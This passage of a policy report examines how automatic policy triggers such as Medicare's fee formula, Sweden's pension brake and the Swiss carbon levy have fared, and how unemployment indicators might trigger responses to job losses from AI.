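The simplest remedy is to reuse the last published figure, but this fails when the labor market changes suddenly. Unemployment rose from 4.4 percent in March 2020 to more than 14 percent in April, and a law that reused the March figure would have offered no extra help in the worst month on record. Another option is to switch to unemployment claims, which states collect as they pay benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor could provide claims figures for the shutdown weeks once the government reopened, but claims miss most unemployed people.

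Even a figure that arrives on time may be revised later. Extended Benefits uses the first estimate of a state's unemployment rate and ignores revisions, under federal rules that Lexaris reproduces. Nobody therefore has to repay benefits because of a revision, but a state can miss an extension because of an error that has since been corrected.

### The dismissal of the head of the statistics bureau

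On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to Sharma's *Donald Trump Fires BLS Chief After Weak Jobs Report* (2025). Within hours, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said the numbers were "rigged" to make him look bad, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025) reported that economists who had served under presidents of both parties defended her.

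Her dismissal is not evidence that anyone altered a figure before or after it. Career civil servants produce the statistics, and the commissioner was the bureau's only political appointee. The job revisions would not have affected a law tied to the unemployment rate, because they come from a survey of employers, while the rate comes from a survey of households.

The episode showed that a president can remove the head of the agency over an unwelcome number. If unemployment of 5.5 percent automatically started billions of dollars in spending, a president who opposed the spending would have a reason to prefer 5.4. Small choices about seasonal adjustment or population estimates could be enough to lower the figure without anyone inventing data. If people distrusted the agency, opponents could also call a correct reading rigged, which would make it easier for Congress to override the trigger.

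The bureau already had the usual protections, including a career staff and a commissioner who normally serves four years. Congress could try to forbid a president from firing the commissioner without good cause, but that would also make it harder to replace a poor one, and the courts might not allow it. A law could instead use two indicators from different institutions, such as the federal survey and state benefit claims, because it would be harder to manipulate both. But if both must cross a threshold, the law will miss more downturns, and if either is enough, it will have more false triggers.

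### When the authority changes the definition

In 2005 Argentina restructured its debt after a financial crisis and gave investors securities that would pay out only if the level and growth of its GDP met certain conditions. In 2014 it changed the base year for measuring GDP, and a dispute followed over whether it owed a payment for 2013 (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

Statisticians use prices from a base year to add up different goods. Suppose a country's factories and farms each produce $100 worth of goods at the old base year's prices, and factory output grows by 10 percent while farm output stays the same. GDP grows from $200 to $210, or 5 percent. If farm goods are worth three times as much at the new base year's prices, GDP grows from $400 to $410, or 2.5 percent. A trigger set at 3 percent fires under the old prices but not under the new ones, even though the country has produced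 the same goods.

Statistical agencies update base years routinely, so a change like this need not be an attempt to avoid paying. In April 2023 a London judge ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion plus interest, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities* (2023). The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024. It accepted the investors' reading of the contract and rejected Argentina's argument that this reading made no commercial sense, according to Brick Court Chambers.

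A written definition that a court could enforce against the government provided a remedy here, but the judgment came more than nine years after the end of the year in question. Such a long wait is manageable for hedge funds, which can collect interest, but not for someone whose unemployment benefits have run out.

A smaller change in the United States helped claimants. The Extended Benefits law does not specify how to round the ratio in its 110 percent look-back test. If a state's average is 8.0 percent now and was 7.3 percent a year ago, the ratio is 109.6 percent. The Department of Labor used to drop the decimal, which gave 109, so the state would have failed the test. In 2011 the department began rounding to the nearest whole number, which gives 110, so the state passes.

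The department argued that rounding suited survey estimates better and matched the statistics bureau's own practice. That is reasonable, but rounding also let officials extend benefits in a state without any change in its unemployment or a vote in Congress. The Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016) eventually put the method into regulation, after a consultation that drew one public comment. Setting such details in advance leaves officials less room to favor one result, but it slows honest improvements.

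### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labor laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. The indicator is the number of employees, which the firm controls. French data show a peak in the number of firms with 49 employees, followed by a lasting drop from 50 upward, a pattern economists call bunching.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate how much the rules cost. Their model assumes that better managers run larger firms and that, without the threshold, the number of firms would decline smoothly with size. The rules must be more expensive if more firms stay just below 50 employees and the shortfall of firms above that size is larger. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, they found that the rules cost about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

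The 2.3 percent applies to the wages of the whole workforce. Suppose each employee costs a firm €40,000 a year. Hiring a 50th brings the wage bill to €2 million, and 2.3 percent of that is €46,000. The 50th employee therefore costs €86,000, more than twice as much as the 49th. A firm that would otherwise have grown to 52 employees may do better to stay at 49.

Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, but this figure depends heavily on how wages adjust. In an earlier version, they estimated a loss of less than 1 percent of GDP if wages could fall freely and more than 5 percent if they could not. They also found that workers lost the most and small firms gained. The estimates leave out what employees gain from the protections, so they don't show that France should abolish the rules. They are better evidence that the sudden jump at 50 employees changes how firms behave.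 A developer whose AI model is just below a regulatory threshold would have a similar incentive to stay below it.

A graduated rule would reduce the incentive. If the 2.3 percent applied only to employees beyond the 49th, the 50th would cost an extra €920 instead of €46,000. This works for a tax but not for duties that cannot be divided, such as setting up a works council. Legislators can spread separate duties over several thresholds, but employers then have more rules to track and may bunch a little below each threshold.

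France made the trigger slower. Since 2020, many of the duties have applied only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five calendar years in a row. A growing firm no longer faces the full cost as soon as it hires its 50th employee, but its employees may wait five years for the protections. If the firm drops to 49 for a year, the count starts again, so a firm in its fifth year still has a reason to shrink.

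## Why are some triggers repealed or overridden while others last?

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a government may abandon a plan it sincerely meant to keep. Suppose it announces that it will never build flood defenses for houses on a river plain. If people believe it, nobody builds there and the government saves the money. But if people build anyway, protecting the houses may be worth the cost, so the government gives in. People who foresee this will build. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when the government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

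A trigger that imposes losses has the same weakness, since the legislature that wrote it can usually repeal it. Some survive anyway, and *Automatic Government* (1988), by the political scientist R. Kent Weaver, suggests one reason. Politicians who tie benefits to prices give up the credit for voting for each increase. Weaver argued that they do this partly because voters punish losses more than they reward gains, so politicians work hard to avoid blame. With an automatic rule, they don't have to make unpopular decisions themselves, and anyone who changes the rule becomes responsible for those decisions again.

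The table lists eight triggers on which to test these ideas.

| Trigger | What it does | Who bears the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate | Cuts doctors' fees if spending is above target | Doctors | Overridden from 2003, repealed in 2015 |
| Independent Payment Advisory Board | Cuts Medicare spending if it grows too fast | Doctors, insurers and other providers | Repealed in 2018 before it ever fired |
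| Medicare funding warning | Asks the president for a proposal | Nobody directly | In force but ignored |
| Swedish pension balancing | Slows pension growth if the system is in deficit | Pensioners and workers | In force but softened |
| US Social Security indexing | Raises benefits with prices | Taxpayers | In force |
| Swiss carbon levy | Raises the levy if emissions are above target | Users of heating fuel | Reached its maximum in 2022 |
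| Swiss debt brake | Caps federal spending | Federal programs in general | In force |
| State Medicaid clauses | End coverage if federal funding falls | Low-income adults and hospitals | Never fired |

### Medicare's cuts to doctors' fees

Medicare, the US health program for older people, pays doctors a set price for each of more than 7,000 services but does not limit how many services they provide. In 1997 Congress tried to control total spending with a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate. Each year officials compared spending on doctors since April 1996 with a target that grew with fees, the number of patients, GDP per person and changes in the law. Fees rose faster than doctors' costs if spending was below the target, and rose more slowly or fell if it was above, until spending returned to the target. The adjustment was limited to 3 percent upward or 7 percent downward in a year,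 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*.

At first a strong economy raised the target quickly. Fees went up by 5.5 percent in 2000 and 5.0 percent in 2001, more than twice the increase in doctors' costs. Then economic growth slowed while spending kept rising, and in 2002 fees fell by 4.8 percent. The formula produced a further cut of 4.4 percent for 2003, but Congress replaced it with an increase and blocked every later cut.

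| Year | Change under the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| 2003 | −4.4% | +1.4% |
| 2007 | −5.0% | 0% |
| Early 2008 | −10.1% | +0.5% |
| Early 2010 | −21.3% | 0% |
| 2012 | −27.4% | 0% |
| 2013 | −26.5% | 0% |

The cuts became so large because of how Congress wrote the overrides. From the end of 2006, each one required officials to calculate the next year's fee as if the override had never happened. Suppose a doctor receives $100 for a visit and the formula requires a 5 percent cut three years in a row. If Congress freezes the fee at $100 for the first two years, the formula's fee still falls to $95.00 and then to $90.25. In the third year it falls to $85.74, so the doctor faces a 14 percent cut all at once.

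Congress could have spread the cuts out instead, under the limit of 7 percent a year. But recovering the extra spending would then have taken more than ten years, and whatever wasn't recovered within ten years would have counted as a cost in official ten-year estimates. Leaving a large cut for the following year made each override look cheaper, but it gave lawmakers a bigger problem the next year. In July 2012 CBO estimated that freezing fees for one year would cost $18.5 billion over a decade, about a fifteenth of the $273.3 billion cost of freezing them for all ten years.

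Congress passed 17 overrides between 2003 and April 2014, some for only a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). Three times in 2010, it let one expire before passing the next. Medicare must wait at least two weeks before paying a claim, which gave Congress enough time to fix the first two lapses. After the third, it had to restore the fees retroactively.

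This resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. By the time a cut was due, doctors had already provided the services that caused it, and lower fees might have led some of them to turn Medicare patients away. The threat of a cut also gave individual doctors no reason to limit services, because a doctor who ordered fewer tests would face the same fee cut as one who ordered more and would earn less in the meantime. Until 2010 the formula also counted drugs that doctors administer but whose prices they do not set. Without the drugs, cumulative spending would have first passed the target in 2005 instead of 2002.

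Repeal had to wait until Congress could agree on a replacement and accept the cost. Spending on doctors slowed, and in February 2013 CBO lowered its estimate of the cost of a ten-year freeze to $138 billion, about half the earlier figure. The Senate voted 92 to 8 for repeal in April 2015, just before a 21 percent cut was due, according to the American Medical Association's *Medicare payment formula bites the dust*. The association represents doctors and had lobbied for repeal for years. Congress replaced the formula with fee changes set in advance by law. The American Action Forum's *MACRA* credits the new law with ending the yearly rescues, but finds that the law's system of rewarding good care has not been shown to meaningfully improve value.

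### Two Medicare triggers that never cut anything

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a stronger trigger for Medicare as a whole. Each year Medicare's chief actuary would compare the five-year average growth in spending per person with a target based at first on inflation and later on GDP. If growth exceeded the target, the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a group of 15 experts, had to propose savings. The health secretary would carry them out unless Congress passed a substitute that saved as much. If the board did nothing, the secretary had to write the proposal, so leaving the seats empty would not have prevented the cuts.

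The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) explains that the board's seats stayed empty because spending had never grown fast enough to require action, so presidents had nominated nobody. In 2017, five-year average growth was about 2.2 percent, below the target of about 2.9 percent, and the actuary expected the trigger to fire for the first time in 2021.

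Congress repealed it in February 2018, three years before that date. The law had forbidden the board to ration care, raise premiums or reduce benefits, so the savings would have come mostly from doctors, insurers and other providers. These groups are well organized, and in *Independent Payment Advisory Board* the AMA claims credit for the repeal. CBO had projected savings of only $15.5 billion between 2015 and 2019, or about 0.4 percent of Medicare spending. So the opponents evidently cared about what the board might do later, and perhaps about losing the chance to lobby Congress over each cut.

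The law's drafters had tried to protect the board from Congress by requiring 60 votes in the Senate to consider a bill that would save less than the board's proposal, and by setting deadlines for debate. But each chamber can change its own procedures, and the House voted in 2013, 2015 and 2017 not to apply those in the law. Congress eventually repealed the board in one section of a large budget law.

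The Medicare funding warning, the soft alarm from 2003, is still in force. Warnings resumed in 2018, and the 2026 warning was the ninth in a row, according to McDermott+'s *Medicare trustees release annual report on Medicare's financial status*. Only George W. Bush, in 2008, has sent Congress the proposal that the warning requires, and the House responded by suspending its deadline for considering the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022), presidents of both parties have argued that Congress cannot constitutionally order them to propose a law.

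The warning is also a poor guide to what should change. Its 45 percent limit applies to general revenue, meaning money other than Medicare's own taxes and premiums. In one example based on 2012 figures, Congress could get back to 45 percent by cutting $59 billion from hospital care, but this would save no general revenue because a payroll tax pays for most hospital care. Since the warning takes no money from anyone, nobody has much reason to fight for its repeal, so its long life is no sign that it works.

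### Sweden's pension brake

Swedish workers pay 16 percent of their earnings into the main public pension, and the state uses the money to pay current pensioners. Pensions normally change each year with average wages, less 1.6 percentage points. In 2001 parliament added a brake that slows this growth when the system owes more than it owns. The indicator is the balance ratio:

Balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) ÷ pension liability

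Officials estimate the contribution asset, the value of future contributions, by multiplying a year's contributions by the average time between paying money in and getting it back as a pension. If the average contributor is 42 and the average pensioner 72, that time is 30 years. The buffer fund holds shares and other investments. When the ratio is below 1, the growth of both pensions and workers' accounts falls by about the size of the gap. If the ratio later rises above 1, both grow faster than usual until they catch up.

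Settergren (2019), who developed the mechanism, explains in *Reasons, design and performance of the Swedish automatic balance mechanism* why the rule leaves out forecasts and expert opinion. Its designers expected any official who judged that pensions had to fall to come under too much political pressure, so they wanted the figures to be "untouched by human minds." Kydland and Prescott described the same danger.

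The financial crisis was the first test. The buffer fund lost 21 percent in 2008, and at year's end the system had assets of 7,184 billion kronor and liabilities of 7,428 billion, a ratio of 0.9672. If the fund had kept its 2007 value, the ratio would have been 0.993. The brake would have reduced pensions by 3.3 percent in 2010. Weak wage growth was already going to lower them by 1.3 percent, so the total fall would have been 4.6 percent (Sundén 2009, *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*).

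Officials published the ratio in March 2009, and the five parties behind the pension reform began discussing a change almost at once. In October parliament decided to value the buffer fund at its average over three years. This raised the ratio to 0.9826 and reduced the fall in pensions in 2010 from 4.6 to 3.0 percent, but the expected fall in 2011 grew from 1.7 to 2.8 percent. The next ratio was even lower, at 0.9549, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2009*.

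Parliament also cut pensioners' taxes, which let it protect these voters without repealing the rule. Settergren notes that lower taxes offset some or all of the loss each time the brake made pensions fall, in 2010, 2011 and 2014. The pension system stayed in balance, but the ordinary budget paid for part of the adjustment.

*Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism* (Barr and Diamond, 2011) shows why pensioners had a stronger complaint than workers. In its example, the brake cuts the growth of a 100-kronor pension by one percentage point for two years, and then growth is faster for two years. The pension is back to normal by the fourth year, but the pensioner never recovers the 4 or so kronor lost along the way. A worker with 1,000 kronor in an account ends up slightly ahead, because the faster growth also applies to money paid in during the slowdown.

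They suggested applying only part of the gap each year, which would spread the loss over more years and more people. Sweden later did this after a 2014 agreement, introducing a damped ratio that passes on a third of the gap. A ratio of 0.97 now reduces growth by 1 percent instead of 3.

In June 2026 parliament added a rule for surpluses, and no party proposed rejecting it, according to IPE, a pensions news service. If the ratio is above 1.15, the rule distributes a third of the excess among everyone in the system. At the 2026 ratio of 1.1695, pensions would have risen by an extra 0.65 percent. The rule first applies in 2027, but Pensionsmyndigheten (2026), the Swedish Pensions Agency, forecast a ratio of 1.1472 for that year, just too low for a payment.

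*The Swedish pension system after twenty years*, by Weaver and Alexander Willén, concludes that a reform like Sweden's can last in a supportive political environment but is not immune to electoral pressure against visible cuts. In Sweden, the support came from a group of parties that had jointly agreed on the reform and negotiated changes to it, so none could easily blame the others for the cuts. The US Congress had no similar agreement between parties to support its cuts to doctors' fees.

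### Benefits that rise with prices

Before 1975, Social Security pensions in the United States kept up with prices only when Congress voted for an increase. A 1972 law made the increases automatic. If prices rise by 3 percent, a monthly benefit of $2,000 becomes $2,060. If prices fall, the benefit stays at $2,000. Benefits stayed flat in this way in 2010 and 2011, after the financial crisis. The Swedish rule has no such floor, which is one reason it caused more trouble for politicians in those years.

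Congress has adjusted Social Security's indexing rule without abandoning it. In 1977, it corrected the original formula, which overcompensated future retirees for inflation. In 1983, when the pension fund was close to running out, Congress delayed that year's increase by six months. The delay saved money every year afterward but was much less visible than a cut in the monthly payment.

Indexing fits Weaver's explanation well. Ending it would not reduce anybody's current check, but it would deny tens of millions of retirees an increase they expect, and they would know which politicians had voted to end it. Taxpayers fund the increase along with everything else in the budget. A promise to pay people more is also easy to keep, so the survival of indexing is weak evidence about whether a trigger that imposes losses would last.

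### Switzerland's levy and debt brake

The Swiss carbon levy is a better test because its trigger raises a tax. The levy applies to heating oil, natural gas and other fossil fuels used for heating and industry. The *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012) listed the possible increases years ahead, with larger increases for larger misses. For example, the levy would rise to 96 francs per tonne in 2018 if emissions in 2016 were above 73 percent of their 1990 level, and to 120 francs if they were above 76 percent.

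The levy went from 60 francs in 2014 to 84 in 2016 and 96 in 2018. In 2020, emissions were 31 percent below their 1990 level, short of the required 33 percent, so the levy rose to 120 francs in 2022, Swissinfo reported. A household that burns 2,000 liters of heating oil a year emits about 5.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the 2022 increase cost it about 127 francs a year. The government returns about two-thirds of the revenue to residents and businesses regardless of how much fuel they use, so households that use little can get back more than they pay.

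In June 2021, voters rejected a new climate law that would have allowed a levy of up to 210 francs. The increase to 120 francs still went ahead six months later because it was already law. If parliament had needed to pass it that summer, it would probably have failed or at least been long delayed. Climate Action Tracker (2022) notes that the government's next proposal limited the levy to 120 francs.

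The levy has stayed at that level, and The Swiss Times' *Why CO2 emissions continue to drop in Switzerland* reports that the law provides for no further increase. Switzerland still plans to halve its emissions by 2030, according to Swissinfo's *Parliamentary resolutions on the revised CO2 Act*. But missing a target no longer raises the levy, because the trigger worked only until it reached its last step and legislators did not add another.

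The debt brake has lasted longer. About 85 percent of Swiss voters approved it in 2001, and it has applied since 2003. It limits federal spending to revenue, adjusted for the state of the economy:

Spending limit = expected revenue × (trend GDP ÷ actual GDP)

If the Swiss government expects revenue of 80 billion francs and the economy is 2 percent below its trend, it may spend about 81.6 billion. In a boom it must run a surplus. The rule therefore avoids the main defect of the US deficit targets of the 1980s, which would have required deeper cuts in a recession. Swiss federal debt fell from about 124 billion francs in 2003 to 97 billion in 2019, though good economic conditions helped.

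Parliament can exceed the limit in an emergency, but only if a majority of each chamber's full membership agrees. It did so for about 30 billion francs of spending during the pandemic. The law normally gives parliament six years to make up for such spending, but parliament extended the deadline to 2035. This exception let parliament respond to the pandemic without repealing the rule. Removing the brake would require another national vote because it is in the constitution.

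### State laws that would end Medicaid coverage

States and the federal government jointly fund Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Under the Affordable Care Act, a state can expand Medicaid to most adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty line, and the federal government pays 90 percent of the cost. In 2025, nine states had laws that would end the expansion if the federal share fell: Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Montana, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Utah and Virginia. Arizona's law would take effect if the share fell below 80 percent, and most of the others would take effect if it fell below 90 percent. Idaho, Iowa and New Mexico had weaker laws that required the state to review the program or limit its costs.

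State legislators mostly wrote these clauses to protect their budgets and to win over colleagues who doubted that federal money would last. If an expansion costs $1 billion a year and the federal government covers 90 percent, the state pays $100 million. The state would pay $500 million if the federal share fell to 50 percent, the lowest rate for the rest of Medicaid.

In early 2025, Republicans in Congress wanted savings to help pay for tax cuts, and lowering the 90 percent federal share was one of the largest options. In most states, the effect on coverage would have depended on later decisions by governors and legislatures, but the trigger states' laws already specified the result, so opponents could name the places where people would lose coverage. Most of the nine trigger states had Republican senators or representatives whose votes the bill needed. In May, House Speaker Mike Johnson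 ruled out a direct cut to the federal share, and the law that passed in July kept it at 90 percent. The law saved money on Medicaid in other ways, including work requirements and limits on the taxes that states use to fund their share of the program.

The clauses were probably not decisive, since hospitals and many governors also opposed the cut. But they seem to have made the cut harder for members of Congress to support. Unlike with sequestration, Congress could not cancel the penalty itself. Nine legislatures would have had to do so separately, and each would have had to replace the lost federal funding. If Congress had cut the share anyway, the people who lost coverage would have had no part in the decision.

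### Comparing the explanations

The size of a loss does not by itself explain whether a trigger lasts. Congress accepted a Medicare fee cut of 4.8 percent in 2002 but blocked one of 4.4 percent a year later, and it repealed the Medicare board although the expected savings were tiny. Under both Medicare triggers, the losses fell on organized groups, while the savings would have been spread over taxpayers and patients. Swiss heating costs, by contrast, are spread over most of the population, and the refund gives many households something to lose if the levy ends.

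The buildup of blocked cuts helps explain why the fee formula was repeatedly overridden and then repealed. Blocked cuts stayed in the formula, so the cut due rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 27.4 percent in 2012, which made another override more likely. By contrast, a missed Swiss emissions target led to a limited increase in the CO2 levy, after which officials compared emissions with the next target. Sweden's brake also carries unpaid losses forward, but damping spreads them over more than one year.

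A rule that stays in force unless legislators act is more likely to last, but only if its opponents have trouble agreeing. The cuts to doctors' fees were also automatic, but Congress passed 17 laws to stop them because both parties wanted to. No such majority formed against the Swiss levy, which rose to 120 francs six months after voters had rejected a new climate law. Swiss institutions may be part of the reason, since the possibility of a referendum makes any law harder to change, automatic or not. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effects of a trigger's design from those of the country that adopted it.

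Weaver's theory also explains why some automatic losses last. Retirees in the United States pay income tax on part of their Social Security benefits if their income is above $25,000, or $32,000 for a couple. Congress set these thresholds in 1983 and did not index them, so inflation pushes more people above them every year. Premiums for Medicare's coverage of doctors and drugs also adjust each year to cover rising costs, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). Neither change requires a vote, and each year's loss is small enough that few people blame a particular politician.

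Social Security is the next large test of whether Congress will let an automatic cut take effect. The trustees expect the program's retirement fund to run out in late 2032, after which its income would cover 78 percent of benefits. Under current law, a retiree due $2,000 a month would then receive $1,560. That cut is about as large as the ones Congress blocked for doctors, and it would affect more than 60 million people. Congress has never let Medicare's hospital fund run out (AARP, 2026), and it will most likely act before this cut takes effect too.

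## Could labor market indicators trigger a response to job losses from AI?

In 2026, three American proposals to prepare for job losses from AI used the unemployment rate as their indicator. Senator Brian Schatz wants federal agencies to prioritize jobs when unemployment is high, Representative Greg Casar wants to raise a tax on AI companies, and Senator Ron Wyden wants to lengthen unemployment benefits. Congress has passed none of them, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

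### Schatz's response at 5.5 percent

Schatz's bill would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*. Regulators and the agencies that run grant and loan programs would then have to prioritize the effects of their decisions on employment. Schatz had not yet introduced the bill when his office described it to Axios.

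The duty would begin automatically, but officials would still decide what it meant in practice. An agency choosing between two bridge projects might pick the one that employs more people, or it might consider jobs and still pick the other. Schatz planned a separate tax on AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining and help state and local governments hire displaced workers.

### Casar's tax on AI companies

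The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, went to two committees after Casar and two colleagues introduced it on August 6. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a commercial summary of the bill, a large AI company would pay the higher of two amounts:

- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes)
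- 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and from certain dealings with related companies

Suppose a company's models process tokens worth $10 billion and it earns $8 billion. The token tax would be $200 million and the revenue tax $240 million, so it would pay the revenue tax. If it gave away more of its service and earned only $5 billion, the revenue tax would drop to $150 million, and it would pay the $200 million token tax instead.

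These rates apply while a measure of unemployment called U-4 is at or below 5.0 percent, and both rise as U-4 rises above that level. U-4 counts unemployed people plus discouraged workers, who want a job and have looked for one in the past year but have stopped because they think there is no work for them. If a town has 1,000 people in its labor force, 40 of them unemployed, and 3 discouraged workers outside the labor force, its ordinary unemployment rate is 4.0 percent and its U-4 rate is 43 / 1,003, or 4.3 percent.

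The tax would fund a Work Protection Administration, named to recall the New Deal's jobs agency. It would give grants to local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people full time in 17 fields, including child care and housing. The tax rate would change without a vote, but the jobs would take longer because officials would have to choose among grant applications before anyone could hire. The Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might include mass unemployment.

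At its starting rates, the tax would not pay for many jobs. If the companies' taxable revenue were $200 billion a year, a 3 percent tax would raise $6 billion. That would support 80,000 jobs at $75,000 each, including health coverage. A rise in national unemployment from 4 to 10 percent would put about 10 million more people out of work. AI companies would presumably earn far more if their products had replaced that many workers, but the rate would still have to rise steeply for the program to employ a large share of those workers.

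### Wyden's longer benefits

Wyden released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes it as draft legislation that expands his 2025 bill, which lengthened benefits in four steps. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent.

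It is unclear whether the 52 weeks include regular benefits. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes them as double the present length, which implies a total of 52. But in the 2025 bill, the top step added 52 weeks to the regular 26, for a total of 78. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) guarantees 26 weeks of regular benefits and, in a separate section, increases the extra weeks when unemployment is high, so the total may still be 78. The 26-week difference is worth $12,350 at the recent national average benefit of $475 a week.

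The bill would also pay Transition Wages to people who retrain after losing a job to AI. Blake reports that these payments could last up to 26 more weeks, and cites a report that workers who retrain could receive income support for up to two years. These figures would be consistent if a worker could receive 26 weeks of regular benefits, 52 extra weeks and 26 weeks of Transition Wages, a total of 104 weeks.

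Weekly benefits would rise too, to 75 percent of a worker's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Someone who had earned $1,200 a week would get $900, or $867 in a state with an average weekly wage of $1,300 and the lowest maximum the bill allows. States would have until January 2028 to comply, so the bill would do little for workers who lost their jobs in 2027.

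### Proposals without a numerical threshold

OpenAI has proposed "adaptive safety nets," in which temporary benefits would start automatically when measures of displacement crossed preset thresholds. The proposal doesn't specify the thresholds, so governments would have to set them before the trigger could work.

Anthropic has sorted its policy ideas into three tiers. It suggests measures such as training grants in nearly any scenario, a tax on tokens if disruption is moderate, and public investment funds with stakes in AI if change is very fast. The tiers describe scenarios, but they don't include an indicator that would trigger a government's move from one tier to the next.

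Other politicians propose acting without waiting for a threshold. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Kelly that would start a fund with $30 billion and add to it through taxes on AI use, digital advertising and AI companies' excess profits. Under the bill, unemployment benefits would replace at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes that the government take a 50 percent stake in large AI companies and pay dividends to the public. These plans avoid the problem of choosing an indicator, but they commit money or property before anyone knows how many jobs AI will eliminate.

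### When the triggers would fire

Suppose national unemployment has been 4.0 percent for a year, then rises by a quarter of a percentage point every month, starting in January, and reaches 10 percent after two years. Every state follows the same path, and U-4 stays 0.3 points above the ordinary rate. The table shows the first month whose data would set off each trigger. For benefits, it uses the steps in Wyden's 2025 bill, which give exact thresholds and averaging periods. It also includes the Extended Benefits trigger that states can choose to adopt under current law.

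| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | 4.75% | 4.5% | Casar: AI tax starts to rise. Wyden (2025): 13 extra weeks |
| November, year 1 | 6.75% | 6.5% | Wyden (2025): 26 extra weeks. Current law: 13 extra weeks in some states |
| December, year 1 | 7.0% | 6.75% | Schatz: agencies put jobs first |
| March, year 2 | 7.75% | 7.5% | Wyden (2025): 39 extra weeks |
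| May, year 2 | 8.25% | 8.0% | Current law: 20 extra weeks in some states |
| July, year 2 | 8.75% | 8.5% | Wyden (2025): 52 extra weeks |

Wyden's 2025 bill would respond in March because the average has by then risen half a point above its recent low. Without that condition, the benefits would start in July, when the average reaches 5.5 percent. Schatz's trigger is slower because it requires two full quarters. Unemployment averages 5.25 percent in the second quarter, 6.0 in the third and 6.75 in the fourth, so his response would begin only after about five million more people are out of work.

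In each case, officials would have to wait until the following month for the data. The AI tax is also annual, so companies might not pay the higher amount until much later. The table assumes that a single month's U-4 rate is enough to raise the tax.

The people who lost their jobs first would get the least help. Someone laid off at the start of January in the first year would use up their 26 weeks of regular benefits around the start of July. Under current law, they would then wait about five months for an extension, even in a state with the optional trigger. Wyden's 2025 bill would extend their benefits to the start of October, but the next 13 weeks would not become available until December. Someone laid off a year later would have no such gap, because the extra weeks would already be available when their regular benefits ended.

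### Total unemployment or jobs lost to AI

All three triggers count unemployment from any cause. This makes them practical to use, because the government already publishes the unemployment rate every month and nobody has to prove why a particular job disappeared. It also means that people laid off in an ordinary recession are treated the same as people who lose their jobs to AI, who have similar bills to pay. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for strengthening support for workers who lose a job for any reason.

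The total rate makes less sense as a guide to how much AI companies should pay. If Casar's tax had existed in April 2020, its rate would have risen sharply because the pandemic had closed restaurants and shops. The government would have had a good reason to create jobs, but AI companies had not caused the layoffs.

A trigger based on total unemployment could also miss job losses from AI. Suppose AI eliminates two million office jobs while a construction boom creates two million others. Total unemployment might barely change, so the trigger would not fire. But a laid-off 55-year-old accountant may be unable to work as a roofer and might need to retrain, even though the national figures look healthy.

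Transition Wages are meant to help the accountant by basing eligibility on why each person lost a job. A New Jersey proposal takes the same approach and would offer 26 more weeks of benefits to workers displaced by AI. These programs could help people during a boom, but someone has to decide which layoffs AI caused.

There may be no single correct figure for how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose a call center with 100 employees loses a fifth of its customers and also buys an AI system that handles 30 percent of calls. It now needs 100 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 employees, so it lays off 44. If we count the effect of AI first, AI eliminated 30 jobs and the loss of customers eliminated another 14. If we count the loss of customers first, it eliminated 20 jobs and AI eliminated 24. Both calculations are correct, but AI's share of the layoffs is 68 percent in the first and 55 percent in the second.

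AI can also eliminate jobs at companies that don't use it. If the call center had lost its customers to a rival with better AI, AI would ultimately have caused all 44 layoffs, but the center's managers might report lost business as the reason.

### Asking employers for the cause

Several bills would have employers report AI's effects on jobs. One, proposed by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and other job effects of AI every quarter, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2025). The Department of Labor would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter, according to Built In. A layoff in early January could therefore be missing from the public figures until the end of May, while the unemployment rate for January normally comes out in February.

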